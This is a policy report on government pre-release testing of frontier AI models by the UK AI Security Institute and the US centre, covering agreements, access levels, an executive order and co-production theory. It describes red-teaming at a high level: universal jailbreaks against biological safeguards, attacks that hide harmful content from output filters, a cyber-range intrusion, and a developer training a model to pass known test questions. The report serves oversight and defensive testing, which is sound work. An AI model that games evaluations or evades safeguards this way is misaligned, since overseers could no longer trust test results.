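# Government Testing of AI Models Before Release: Agreements, Bargaining Power and Institutional Theory

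## What pre-release testing is and who takes part

Pre-release testing evaluates an AI model's capabilities or safeguards before its developer makes the model generally available. Developers run such tests themselves. Since 2023, governments have also tested some frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. The two main public bodies involved are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, or "the UK institute") and a centre within the American standards agency NIST that has had three names in three years ("the US centre"). Neither body can forbid a release or order a developer to hand over a model.

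### Two kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone cause serious harm. A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections hold when somebody tries to get round them. These safeguards include the refusals a developer trains into the model and the filters it puts on inputs and outputs. Someone measuring capabilities wants the safeguards off, because a refusal hides what the model knows, whereas a safeguard test needs them exactly as they will be when the public uses the model.

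An example of the first kind is a capability test whose results the UK institute published on 1 December 2026. Its staff built a simulated computer network, called Zero Energy, for a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login. Its task was to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password in the research part of the network. The testers gave it only that objective, and the designers had planted no route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours,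 presumably for a single fast run.

The institute attached many caveats to its findings. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. One can therefore infer little from the test about how the models would fare against a company with a competent security team. But better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance might have improved the models' results, and the institute called its findings a floor on what the models can do.

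One example of a safeguard test is the UK institute's testing of GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. According to Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow writing for the think tank CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the model's protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI fixed all of them. She writes that the flaws would have allowed users to develop biological weapons. A safeguard test alone cannot establish that, because getting past a refusal shows only that the model will answer. A capability test is needed to show whether the answer would bring anyone closer to a weapon.

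*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK institute wrote before it changed its name, describes its testing methods. The fastest method uses automated question sets, with other AI models grading the answers against expert-written rubrics. Agent tests give the model tools and a task with many steps. In expert red teaming, specialists try to draw out dangerous help or break the model's safeguards. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. The institute's pilot scheme started with automated tests and moved on to the slower methods only if something looked worrying. The light tier took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and the standard tier's tests took another one to two weeks. The most thorough tier took several weeks, which is a long time in a developer's release schedule.

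No combination of these tests can certify that a model is safe. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluation was not strong enough to rule out all risks. A test can find a danger, but finding none is weak evidence that none exists, especially if the test was short and the testers had limited access.

### Levels of access

What testers can learn depends on the access the developer gives them. The lowest level is the public interface, where testers send the model prompts by hand or through a program, as a customer would. This is enough to test many safeguards and a fair range of capabilities. But the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer could watch the test. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Billy Perrigo describes a compromise between British officials and the companies. The companies would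 keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would keep classified information out of their prompts. The testers used stand-ins, such as asking about a harmless virus instead of the dangerous one they were worried about. They reasoned that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice about the first could also give it about the second.

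A second level of access is to a version of the model with reduced safeguards. The public never sees this version, so the developer has to prepare it or lift restrictions for the testers. The US centre, then called CAISI, stated in May 2026 that developers frequently supply such models and that its agreements also support testing in classified environments. Classified testing would remove the need for stand-ins, at least where a developer agrees to it.

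Developers may also give testers internal documents about how they made and checked the model. These might include training records, the developer's own safety results and its deployment plans. A tester can use them to check the company's claims and to look for problems that showed up in development but that a few weeks of prompting would miss. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the US Congress in November 2026 would require developers to give the government information on training, safety tests and deployment plans along with the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

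The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, unobserved by the developer, and can train it further, study what happens inside it, or leak it. The British government asked for weights in 2023, but the companies refused because the weights are their most valuable property and giving them to one government would invite requests from others. Officials dropped the request once they saw that a chat interface was enough for the tests they wanted to run. TIME reported that, as of January 2025, the institute also lacked the infrastructure and expertise to examine weights. Irving said it would ask again if it needed them.

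### The UK institute and the US centre

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. By then Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise early access to their models. On 14 February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it does not have the legal independence of, say, a central bank.

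The institute was founded to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier models are. Its remit has since grown towards standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, proposed working out good technical practice with developers. The institute said this work might later inform formal standards, but that it was not seeking to mandate requirements. Seven weeks later Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's evaluations to AI companies and its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

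The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as its British counterpart. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a move away from regulation. The centre's core job of testing frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks stayed much the same, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out. Lutnick also made the centre the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". As of May 2026 no statute had given the centre a permanent legal basis, and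 by November it had no permanent leader.

The UK institute has far more resources than the US centre. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that in October 2024 the UK institute had dozens of researchers and the US centre had around a dozen staff. The centre's allocation is still $10 million a year, which Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, implying a UK budget of around $80 million. An older comparison, which gives the UK ten times the US budget, is less reliable because it compares £100 million in UK funding, which Araujo and colleagues list as running until 2030, with a US allocation for 2024/2025.

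Output is harder to compare. According to CEPA, the UK institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, and the US centre had counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. These figures count different things (models and evaluations), and neither measures how thorough the tests were.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, also takes part in classified testing, and its director determines which models have cyber capabilities above a classified threshold. The European Union's AI Office evaluates general-purpose models and also regulates AI under the EU's AI Act, so it has the legal powers that the British and American testers lack. Ten other countries have set up organisations like the UK institute, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

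### Whether this is a public–private partnership

Officials call the testing agreements partnerships, but they look rather different from the public–private partnerships used to build roads and hospitals. In its classical form, a public–private partnership is a long contract, often for decades, in which a company builds or runs something for the public. The state or users pay the company, the two sides share the financial risk, and the contract specifies what the company must deliver.

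| Feature | Classical partnership | Testing agreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Long and hard to reopen | OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US centre in August 2024 and had renegotiated by May 2026 |
| Payment | State or users pay the company | CAISI mentions none in its public account |
| Risk | Contract divides possible losses | CAISI describes no such division |
| Outputs | Contract sets a measurable service | Evaluations, research and shared information; any change to the product is voluntary |

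Like the classical form, a testing agreement is a written arrangement between a state and a company in which both contribute something. The developer provides the model. The public body provides testers and, in some fields, secret knowledge about weapons and attackers that no company has. A research collaboration is probably the closer comparison. The difference matters because a road builder that abandons its contract owes damages, while there is no sign that a developer would owe anything if it stopped sharing models.

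### Why either side agrees

A government that tests only after release learns about a danger when the public already has the model. If it tests before release, the developer can still strengthen a safeguard or delay the launch, and officials can warn hospitals or banks. Who runs the tests also affects how far the results can be trusted. Until the UK institute began work, tests of this kind took place only inside companies, which had a commercial reason to carry on whatever the results. British officials argued that democracies needed people of their own who could audit these systems if they wanted any influence over decisions about them. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Burnham used the institute in this way when he told a parliamentary committee that it believes, though not with certainty, that AI capabilities could outpace the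 ability to control them. The US centre also aims to compare American models with foreign competitors.

Developers get free expert criticism, some of it from people with security clearances, and a chance to fix flaws before customers or attackers find them. They may also gain credibility. When Microsoft signed agreements with both bodies in May 2026, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, cited trust and early warning of misuse as reasons, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Companies can be expected to give such reasons in public, but they may also have private ones, such as wanting to stay on good terms with governments that could make testing compulsory. Still, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, which suggests it doesn't see the tests purely as a burden.

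### Chronology

- November 2023: The UK hosts the Bletchley Park summit, and the British and American governments announce their AI safety institutes.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign agreements giving the US centre access to models before release.
- 14 February 2025: The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The Trump administration renames the US centre CAISI.
- 5 May 2026: The US centre announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
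- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the basis for a voluntary period of government access of up to 30 days.
- 3 August 2026: The White House declares the voluntary testing framework under that order final but does not disclose the document, as reported by Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
- 24 September 2026: Politico reports that the White House has asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies finish their reviews; access returns after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.
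- 3 December 2026: Companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September agree to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

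## What the agreements provide

Governments and developers have published only part of what they agreed about testing. The US centre has announced its agreements but appears not to have released their text. The British government has published memoranda with several developers, but these also cover many other subjects and give testing only a few lines. President Trump's order of June 2026 is public in full, but the framework for carrying it out was still secret in September. A term is described below as "not public" if no known text or official statement settles it, though the signed agreement may well address it.

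### The US centre's agreements

The US centre made its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Both were memorandums of understanding, which state what two sides intend to do but are usually not enforceable. According to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, the agreements gave the centre access to new models before and after release, and the centre would advise the companies on making the models safer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes the phrase "major new models" for what each company would share. The definition of "major" is not public. It matters because developers often release small upgrades between big launches, and a small upgrade can still add a dangerous skill.

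On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its announcement also said that earlier partnerships had been renegotiated, but news reports differ on which ones. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* attributes the new terms to the three companies in the announcement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson referring to "ongoing" partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios is more likely to be right, because OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that already had publicly announced agreements. CAISI said the new terms reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy programme of July 2025. Which clauses changed is not public.

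The agreements allow tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. Later assessments are useful because a developer can change a model's safeguards or connect it to new tools after launch. The parties have not published how many days before launch the developer must hand over the model, how long a test lasts or how long the agreement runs. The notice period is probably the most important of these, because testers who get a model four days before launch can run automated question sets but not weeks of expert red teaming, whatever the other terms are.

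Developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards, but whether the agreements require this is not public. A company could presumably supply such a version for a cyber test and withhold it for a biological one.

Nextgov/FCW reports that the tests will take place in classified settings, but CAISI's wording also allows for unclassified tests. There is no public account of how a company's model gets into a classified setting. The developer would presumably have to install the model on government-approved machines or set up an approved connection to its own machines. Installing it on government-approved machines would bring the weights much closer to the government than the British arrangement of 2023 did.

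Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. They pass on their comments through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies that the centre convenes. This gives the centre, which has few staff, access to expertise it could not afford to hire. A company that signs with the centre may therefore be showing its model to several agencies. There is no public information on whether the company can refuse one of them or what an agency may do with what it learns. It is also unclear how far up the government the results go. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

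The terms governing the centre's right to publish are not public either. The centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and concluded that they lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. By August 2026 Congress was asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports. It could have stopped because the renegotiated agreements gave companies a veto over publication, because officials decided to keep quiet, or because a small staff without a permanent director had no time. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the text of the agreements.

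CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations, but it is unclear how many were pre-release tests, because it gave the figure straight after describing tests before release, assessments after release and other research. The total includes some state-of-the-art models that companies had not released by May 2026. CAISI did not list the models or break down the results.

The company doesn't want competitors to learn how its model works. The testers need to keep their questions secret, partly because some would concern weapons and partly because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to refuse just those. The confidentiality terms covering this information are not public.

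After a bad result, the centre gives the company feedback, and the company decides whether to change the model. It is not public whether any company has promised to delay a launch while it fixes a serious flaw, or even to tell the centre what it has done. The terms for leaving an agreement are not public either. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the May agreements and praised the centre for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis".

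Microsoft has disclosed more about its part in the agreement. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with NIST on adversarial assessments, which look for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways a system fails. The two will develop shared datasets, frameworks and workflows. Microsoft is therefore helping to design the kind of tests that the centre may then run on Microsoft's models.

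### The UK institute's agreements

British access dates back to a multilateral arrangement made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists the parties as the European Union, ten countries including the UK and the US, and nine companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Government agencies were to test next-generation models before and after deployment. xAI, which signed with the US centre in 2026, was not on the list.

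The British government has since made separate agreements with individual developers. The most informative published text is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Most of it covers subjects other than testing. Google DeepMind may lend engineers to government departments, will try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum, and will give British scientists priority access to its research tools. The testing provision, half a sentence long, gives the UK institute "priority technical access to its frontier models".

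That phrase contains no date, so it does not require access before release. "Technical access" could mean a connection to the finished product or something much deeper, and it is unclear whom the institute has priority over. The company has gone further than the wording requires, since a parliamentary question from January 2026 referred to its having given the institute Gemini 3 before deployment.

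The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature. If the parties signed around the time of publication, on 11 December 2025, it expires around December 2028. It is voluntary, is not legally binding and creates no financial commitments. It has no exit clause, but the parties hardly need one because the agreement does not bind them. One clause provides that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competitions for government contracts. On paper, this removes an obvious way for the British government to reward cooperation.

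The memorandum requires the parties to follow data-protection law and to make a separate agreement before they process personal data. It has no clause on trade secrets or on keeping test questions secret. Such terms are presumably in another document, since the institute was already testing Google DeepMind's models before the memorandum. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement. It provides for shared data and joint publications, but that does not settle who may publish test results. The first research topics are AI's economic effects and the monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes out before it answers.

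The memoranda with the other two leading developers are looser, at least in their testing provisions. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and not legally binding. It commits the two sides to collaborate on understanding security risks, and this collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) came out on the day the government renamed the institute, and it opens with a statement of shared intentions.

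Microsoft's agreement with the institute, like its American one, dates from May 2026. Microsoft says it covers research on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards around them, and a study of how conversational AI interacts with people in sensitive contexts. Describing the two agreements together, the company says they also cover tests of its frontier models. It is not public how early the institute gets those models or in what form.

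It is sometimes clearer what developers have given the AI Security Institute than what they promised it. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards. This saves a lot of time, because a tester who knows, for example, that a filter reads only the model's final answer can go straight to attacks that hide the harmful part from the filter. The institute has also tested models with the safeguards off, as it did in the Zero Energy network. It is not public whether any developer has a duty to allow this, or where the tests run.

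The British government generally does not disclose which models the institute receives. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access as Google DeepMind. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a website that republishes parliamentary records, reproduces the reply from Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible. He declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, and added that the institute aims to publish results where possible. The government seems more willing to disclose access when the news is good. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its spokesperson volunteered that the institute had received two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before release. It is not public whether a developer can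 veto the publication of results.

Under this policy, outsiders can't easily distinguish an unpublished test from one that never happened. In September 2026 Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story, reported that Anthropic had not shared its latest version of Mythos with the institute and had given no explanation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic declined to submit a model twice within a month, though the second time followed a request from the US government. So a developer can hold back a single model without leaving the agreement, and the British government may not announce it. Access can also stop because of a government that never signed the agreement, as the US request shows. That request also covered OpenAI, and the Trump administration had dropped it by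 11 October, according to the Telegraph report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

A member also asked Narayan what the government could do to delay or prohibit a release if the institute found that a model posed a serious risk of helping people to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In his answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), he cited the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector, laws that protect against chemical and biological incidents, and the institute's partnership with developers. None of these is a power to stop a company from releasing a model to the public, and the omission suggests that the government has no such power.

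### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

Unlike both sets of agreements, the June 2026 order is published in full, in the Federal Register, as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section, on frontier models, gave three departments 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for access. The three are the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The Department of Commerce, to which the US centre belongs, has only a consulting role through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention the centre. A developer could therefore give the same model to two groups of American testers on different terms. How the two arrangements fit together is not public.

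The benchmarking process measures advanced cyber capabilities and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that excelled at designing pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Read strictly, the order has the director of the NSA decide where the threshold lies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. It is less explicit about who applies the threshold to each model, though in practice the NSA presumably does both. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of seeing the full result.

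Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order's stated purposes for this early release are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order directs officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A utility with early access could look for vulnerabilities in its own systems before attackers had an equally capable model.

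The 30-day period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer who gave the government three days would still comply with the order. The order sets no minimum gap between the release to partners and the general release, so it would allow a developer to release the model to the public one day after partners receive it.

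The order is more specific about secrecy than the published British memoranda. It lists requirements for access covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but it doesn't spell them out, and the actual terms are not public. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or other law. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

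Section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. If the NSA's tests go badly, the agencies can warn the developer and ask for a delay, but they cannot use the section to impose one. This limit applies only to section 3. The order leaves other legal powers unchanged, and the administration used a different route when it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals earlier in 2026.

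In early May 2026 Axios reported that the administration was considering preclearance of new models, which the order's final text expressly rules out. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an account by the law firm Taft, reports that the White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over concerns that the order could harm American competitiveness. The draft had given the government 90 days to review a model. On 2 June Trump privately signed a version that gave it 30 days.

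The cut probably matters more for repairs than for tests. The UK institute's most thorough tests took several weeks, so 30 days would be enough for one round if the testers were ready on the first day, but would leave little time for the developer to fix a flaw and for the testers to check the fix. But 90 days is a long time to hold back a product in an industry that launches new models every few months, and a developer might have declined to take part if the voluntary wait were that long. The Congressional Research Service lists three weaknesses of the final order: major developers may still decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

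### The August framework

The framework was due on 1 August 2026. An official said that the administration had finished it on time and was discussing the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The official also confirmed that the framework was voluntary and tested for cyber capabilities, as was already clear from the order. The White House withheld the document and would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Wang reports that the testing metrics were also withheld.

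It is also unclear how much developers contributed to the framework. The order called for agencies to design it "with AI developers". Yet on the day the White House declared it final, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that companies were being asked to review it. A few companies may have helped write it before the White House invited the rest to join, or "final" may have meant final on the government's side. Four days later, Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) still described many details of the process as confidential.

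CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not yet released the text. There is no sign that it has done so since, or that anyone has published a list of the companies that joined.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Developers could aim to stay just below a published threshold, and published test tasks would soon end up in training data. But the government could reveal the procedure, including how long the NSA has to decide, who keeps the results and how a company withdraws, without helping attackers or developers who wanted to cheat. Outsiders currently can't check whether a participating company is keeping to the terms.

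The August framework is separate from the safety accord that Trump and leading AI companies signed in September 2026. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary guidelines under which companies monitor themselves. The companies also promised to embed outside experts in their development process, with the power to blow the whistle. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX AI signed the accord, but this is not evidence that they joined the framework.

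### The three arrangements compared

| Question | US centre's agreements | UK institute's agreements | June 2026 order and August framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which models? | "Major new models" in 2024; definition not public | Google DeepMind: "frontier models"; full coverage not public | Models above a cyber threshold; threshold not public |
| When? | Before and after release; notice period not public | Before and after release; notice period not public | Before release to trusted partners |
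| For how long? | Length of tests and agreements not public | Google DeepMind memorandum: 36 months; length of tests not public | Up to 30 days of access |
| Are safeguards removed? | Frequently; any duty not public | In some tests; any duty not public | Not public |
| Where do tests run? | Classified settings possible; details not public | Not public | Benchmarking is classified; location not public |
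| Who sees the results? | The centre and evaluators from other agencies; company gets feedback; limits not public | The institute; rules for sharing not public | Agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Who may publish? | Not public | Institute aims to publish where possible; developers' rights not public | Not public |
| How do the parties protect secrets? | Not public | Data-protection law; other terms not public | Order lists the subjects; terms not public |
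| What follows a bad result? | Feedback and voluntary changes; any further duty not public | Work with the developer on fixes; minister named no power to stop a release | No power under section 3 to stop a release; other steps not public |
| How does a party leave? | Not public | Google DeepMind memorandum: not binding, no exit clause | Participation is voluntary; procedure not public |

### An imagined model under the order

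Suppose an American developer has nearly finished Heron, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and decides to use the framework. The order sets only the 30-day maximum, so the other intervals here are invented.

- **11 January 2027:** The developer asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model. It is free not to ask. The agencies run their classified benchmarks on the unfinished version.
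- **25 January:** The NSA finds that Heron is above the threshold. It has taken two weeks, but the order sets no deadline. If Heron had fallen below the threshold, the order's procedure would have ended here, and the developer could still have sent the model to the US centre under a separate agreement.
- **1 February:** The developer gives the government access. It plans to release Heron to trusted partners on 3 March, so this is the earliest day on which the 30-day period can begin.
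- **1 February to 2 March:** Government testers work on Heron under the confidentiality terms. Meanwhile officials and the developer agree on the trusted partners, among them an electricity company and a group of community banks.
- **3 March:** The partners receive Heron and start looking for weaknesses in their own systems. If the electricity company finds a flaw in widely used software, it can turn to the clearinghouse that the order set up under the Treasury, which checks such flaws and coordinates the distribution of patches.
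- **31 March:** The developer releases Heron to the public. It chose this date itself.

Suppose that on 20 February, eleven days before the partners receive Heron, the testers discover that it can break into a common type of hospital network. The agencies can tell the developer, ask it to wait, and start warning hospitals. But if the developer thinks the risk is acceptable, or expects a competitor to launch a similar model that week, it can keep to its dates, because nothing in section 3 requires it to wait.

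The May draft would have given the testers more time. If its 90 days also ended with the release to trusted partners, access could have begun on 3 December 2026, and a discovery at the same point in the testing would have come on 22 December, ten weeks before the release. But Heron was still unfinished in January, so the developer would have had to submit a much earlier version or delay the release to partners by up to two months.

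A similar problem arises within the 30 days. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, and two weeks of extra training in February could make Heron better at hacking than the version the NSA assessed. The order has no rule on whether the developer must resubmit the model. The August framework may have one, but that is not public.

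## The view that state and developer produce the testing together

The June 2026 order told federal agencies to design their testing framework with AI developers, and Microsoft is helping NIST devise adversarial assessments. On one view of the agreements, government and developers have to produce the testing together because neither could do it alone. Scholars of public administration call this co-production, in which a public body and outside parties both contribute inputs to a public service. The idea works well for finding and repairing weak safeguards, but much less well for deciding whether a model is fit to release, because the developer has a financial interest in selling it.

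### Co-production in theory

The political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University developed the idea in the 1970s, partly through research on policing. Police officers can do little about crime if residents don't report it or give evidence.

Roger Parks and colleagues (1981), in *Consumers as Coproducers of Public Services*, asked when it makes sense to combine the work of paid officials with that of the people who use a service. The answer depends largely on whether one input can replace the other or each needs the other. In refuse collection, the inputs are mostly interchangeable. A household can carry its bins to the street or the crew can fetch them, and the sensible split depends on whose time costs less. Teaching needs both inputs, because a teacher cannot educate a pupil who does no work.

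The effect of a developer's withdrawal from testing depends on how its effort combines with the officials' effort. Let R be the officials' effort, C the outsiders' effort and Q the amount of service. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, Q = aR + bC, and officials still produce something when C is zero. If the inputs depend on each other, a simple formula is Q = cR^d × C^e, with all the constants positive, and output falls to zero when either side stops. A developer who withdraws therefore makes testing worse or more expensive in the first case, but can end it in the second.

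Ostrom (1996), in *Crossing the Great Divide*, concentrated on complementary inputs, where each side's work makes the other's more productive. In one of her cases, a sewer programme in Brazilian cities, residents helped plan and maintain the small pipes running through their blocks, while the public agency built the trunk lines. She thought such arrangements were more likely to succeed if the inputs were complementary, the law left both sides free to act, each side could make commitments the other believed, and both had incentives to contribute.

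Anuradha Joshi and Mick Moore (2004), in *Institutionalised Co-production*, narrowed the idea of co-production to regular, long-term relationships between state agencies and organised groups of citizens, in which both contribute substantial resources. They explicitly included regulation among the services that can be co-produced. In one of their cases, a Ghanaian transport union collected income tax from its members for the state.

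Tina Nabatchi, Alessandro Sancino and Mariafrancesca Sicilia (2017) describe in *Varieties of Participation in Public Services* how outsiders can take part at different stages of a service. In AI testing, joint design means choosing what to test and writing the tasks together. Joint delivery means running the tests together, with the developer providing the model and the government providing the testers. Joint assessment means judging together what the results show and how good the testing was. A developer could be essential to delivery even if it should have no role in assessment.

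Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, uses "co-production" in a different sense. In *States of Knowledge* (2004), she argues that the ways people know the world and the ways they organise society shape each other. Someone using her sense might ask how a cyber benchmark comes to define which models the American government treats as dangerous, and how the agencies that run the benchmark gain authority from it. Those questions would arise even if the state did all the testing alone. This section uses Ostrom's sense, which is about who contributes what.

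Officials don't seem to use the word "co-production" in either sense. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) uses the verbs "collaborate" and "assisted". The titles and summaries of UK AISI's blog posts from February 2024 to October 2026 mention partnerships and collaborations but never co-production. The label comes from analysts, and no signatory to the agreements has committed to meeting Ostrom's conditions.

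### What each side has that the other lacks

The case for this view starts with the developer's control of a closed model, which runs on the developer's machines. Only the developer can hand over an unreleased version, turn off the filters, explain how the safeguards fit together, or change any of it afterwards. The state has classified knowledge about weapons and attackers, and testers whose salaries don't depend on the launch.

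Nuclear weapons are probably the clearest example. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, on a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from innocent ones. The company's engineers would struggle to tell the two apart without help from people with classified knowledge, and the agency cannot install a filter on Claude itself. Anthropic has used the classifier on real conversations and reports that early data suggests it performs well, though this is the company's own assessment. In a second post, Anthropic credits "government domain expertise and industry technical capabilities". This is close to the multiplicative case, because there would be no useful filter if either contribution were missing.

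### The safeguard collaborations of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with the two public bodies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two projects.

The UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. It also switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts and built special configurations in response to the testers' findings. The institute supplied people who understood both biosecurity and attacks on AI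 systems. They looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that each work across a wide range of forbidden requests. The teams met about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute tried again.

The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. CEPA says OpenAI fixed every flaw, which goes further than OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says it "triaged" the reports (sorted them by urgency and type). Some led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to extra training for its filters. These changes may cover all the reports, but OpenAI doesn't say that they do.

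OpenAI also reports the institute's opinion that the full moderation system became substantially stronger. Towards the end, testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that triggered many alerts. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker at this stage and eventually ban them. The tests could not confirm this prediction because OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers.

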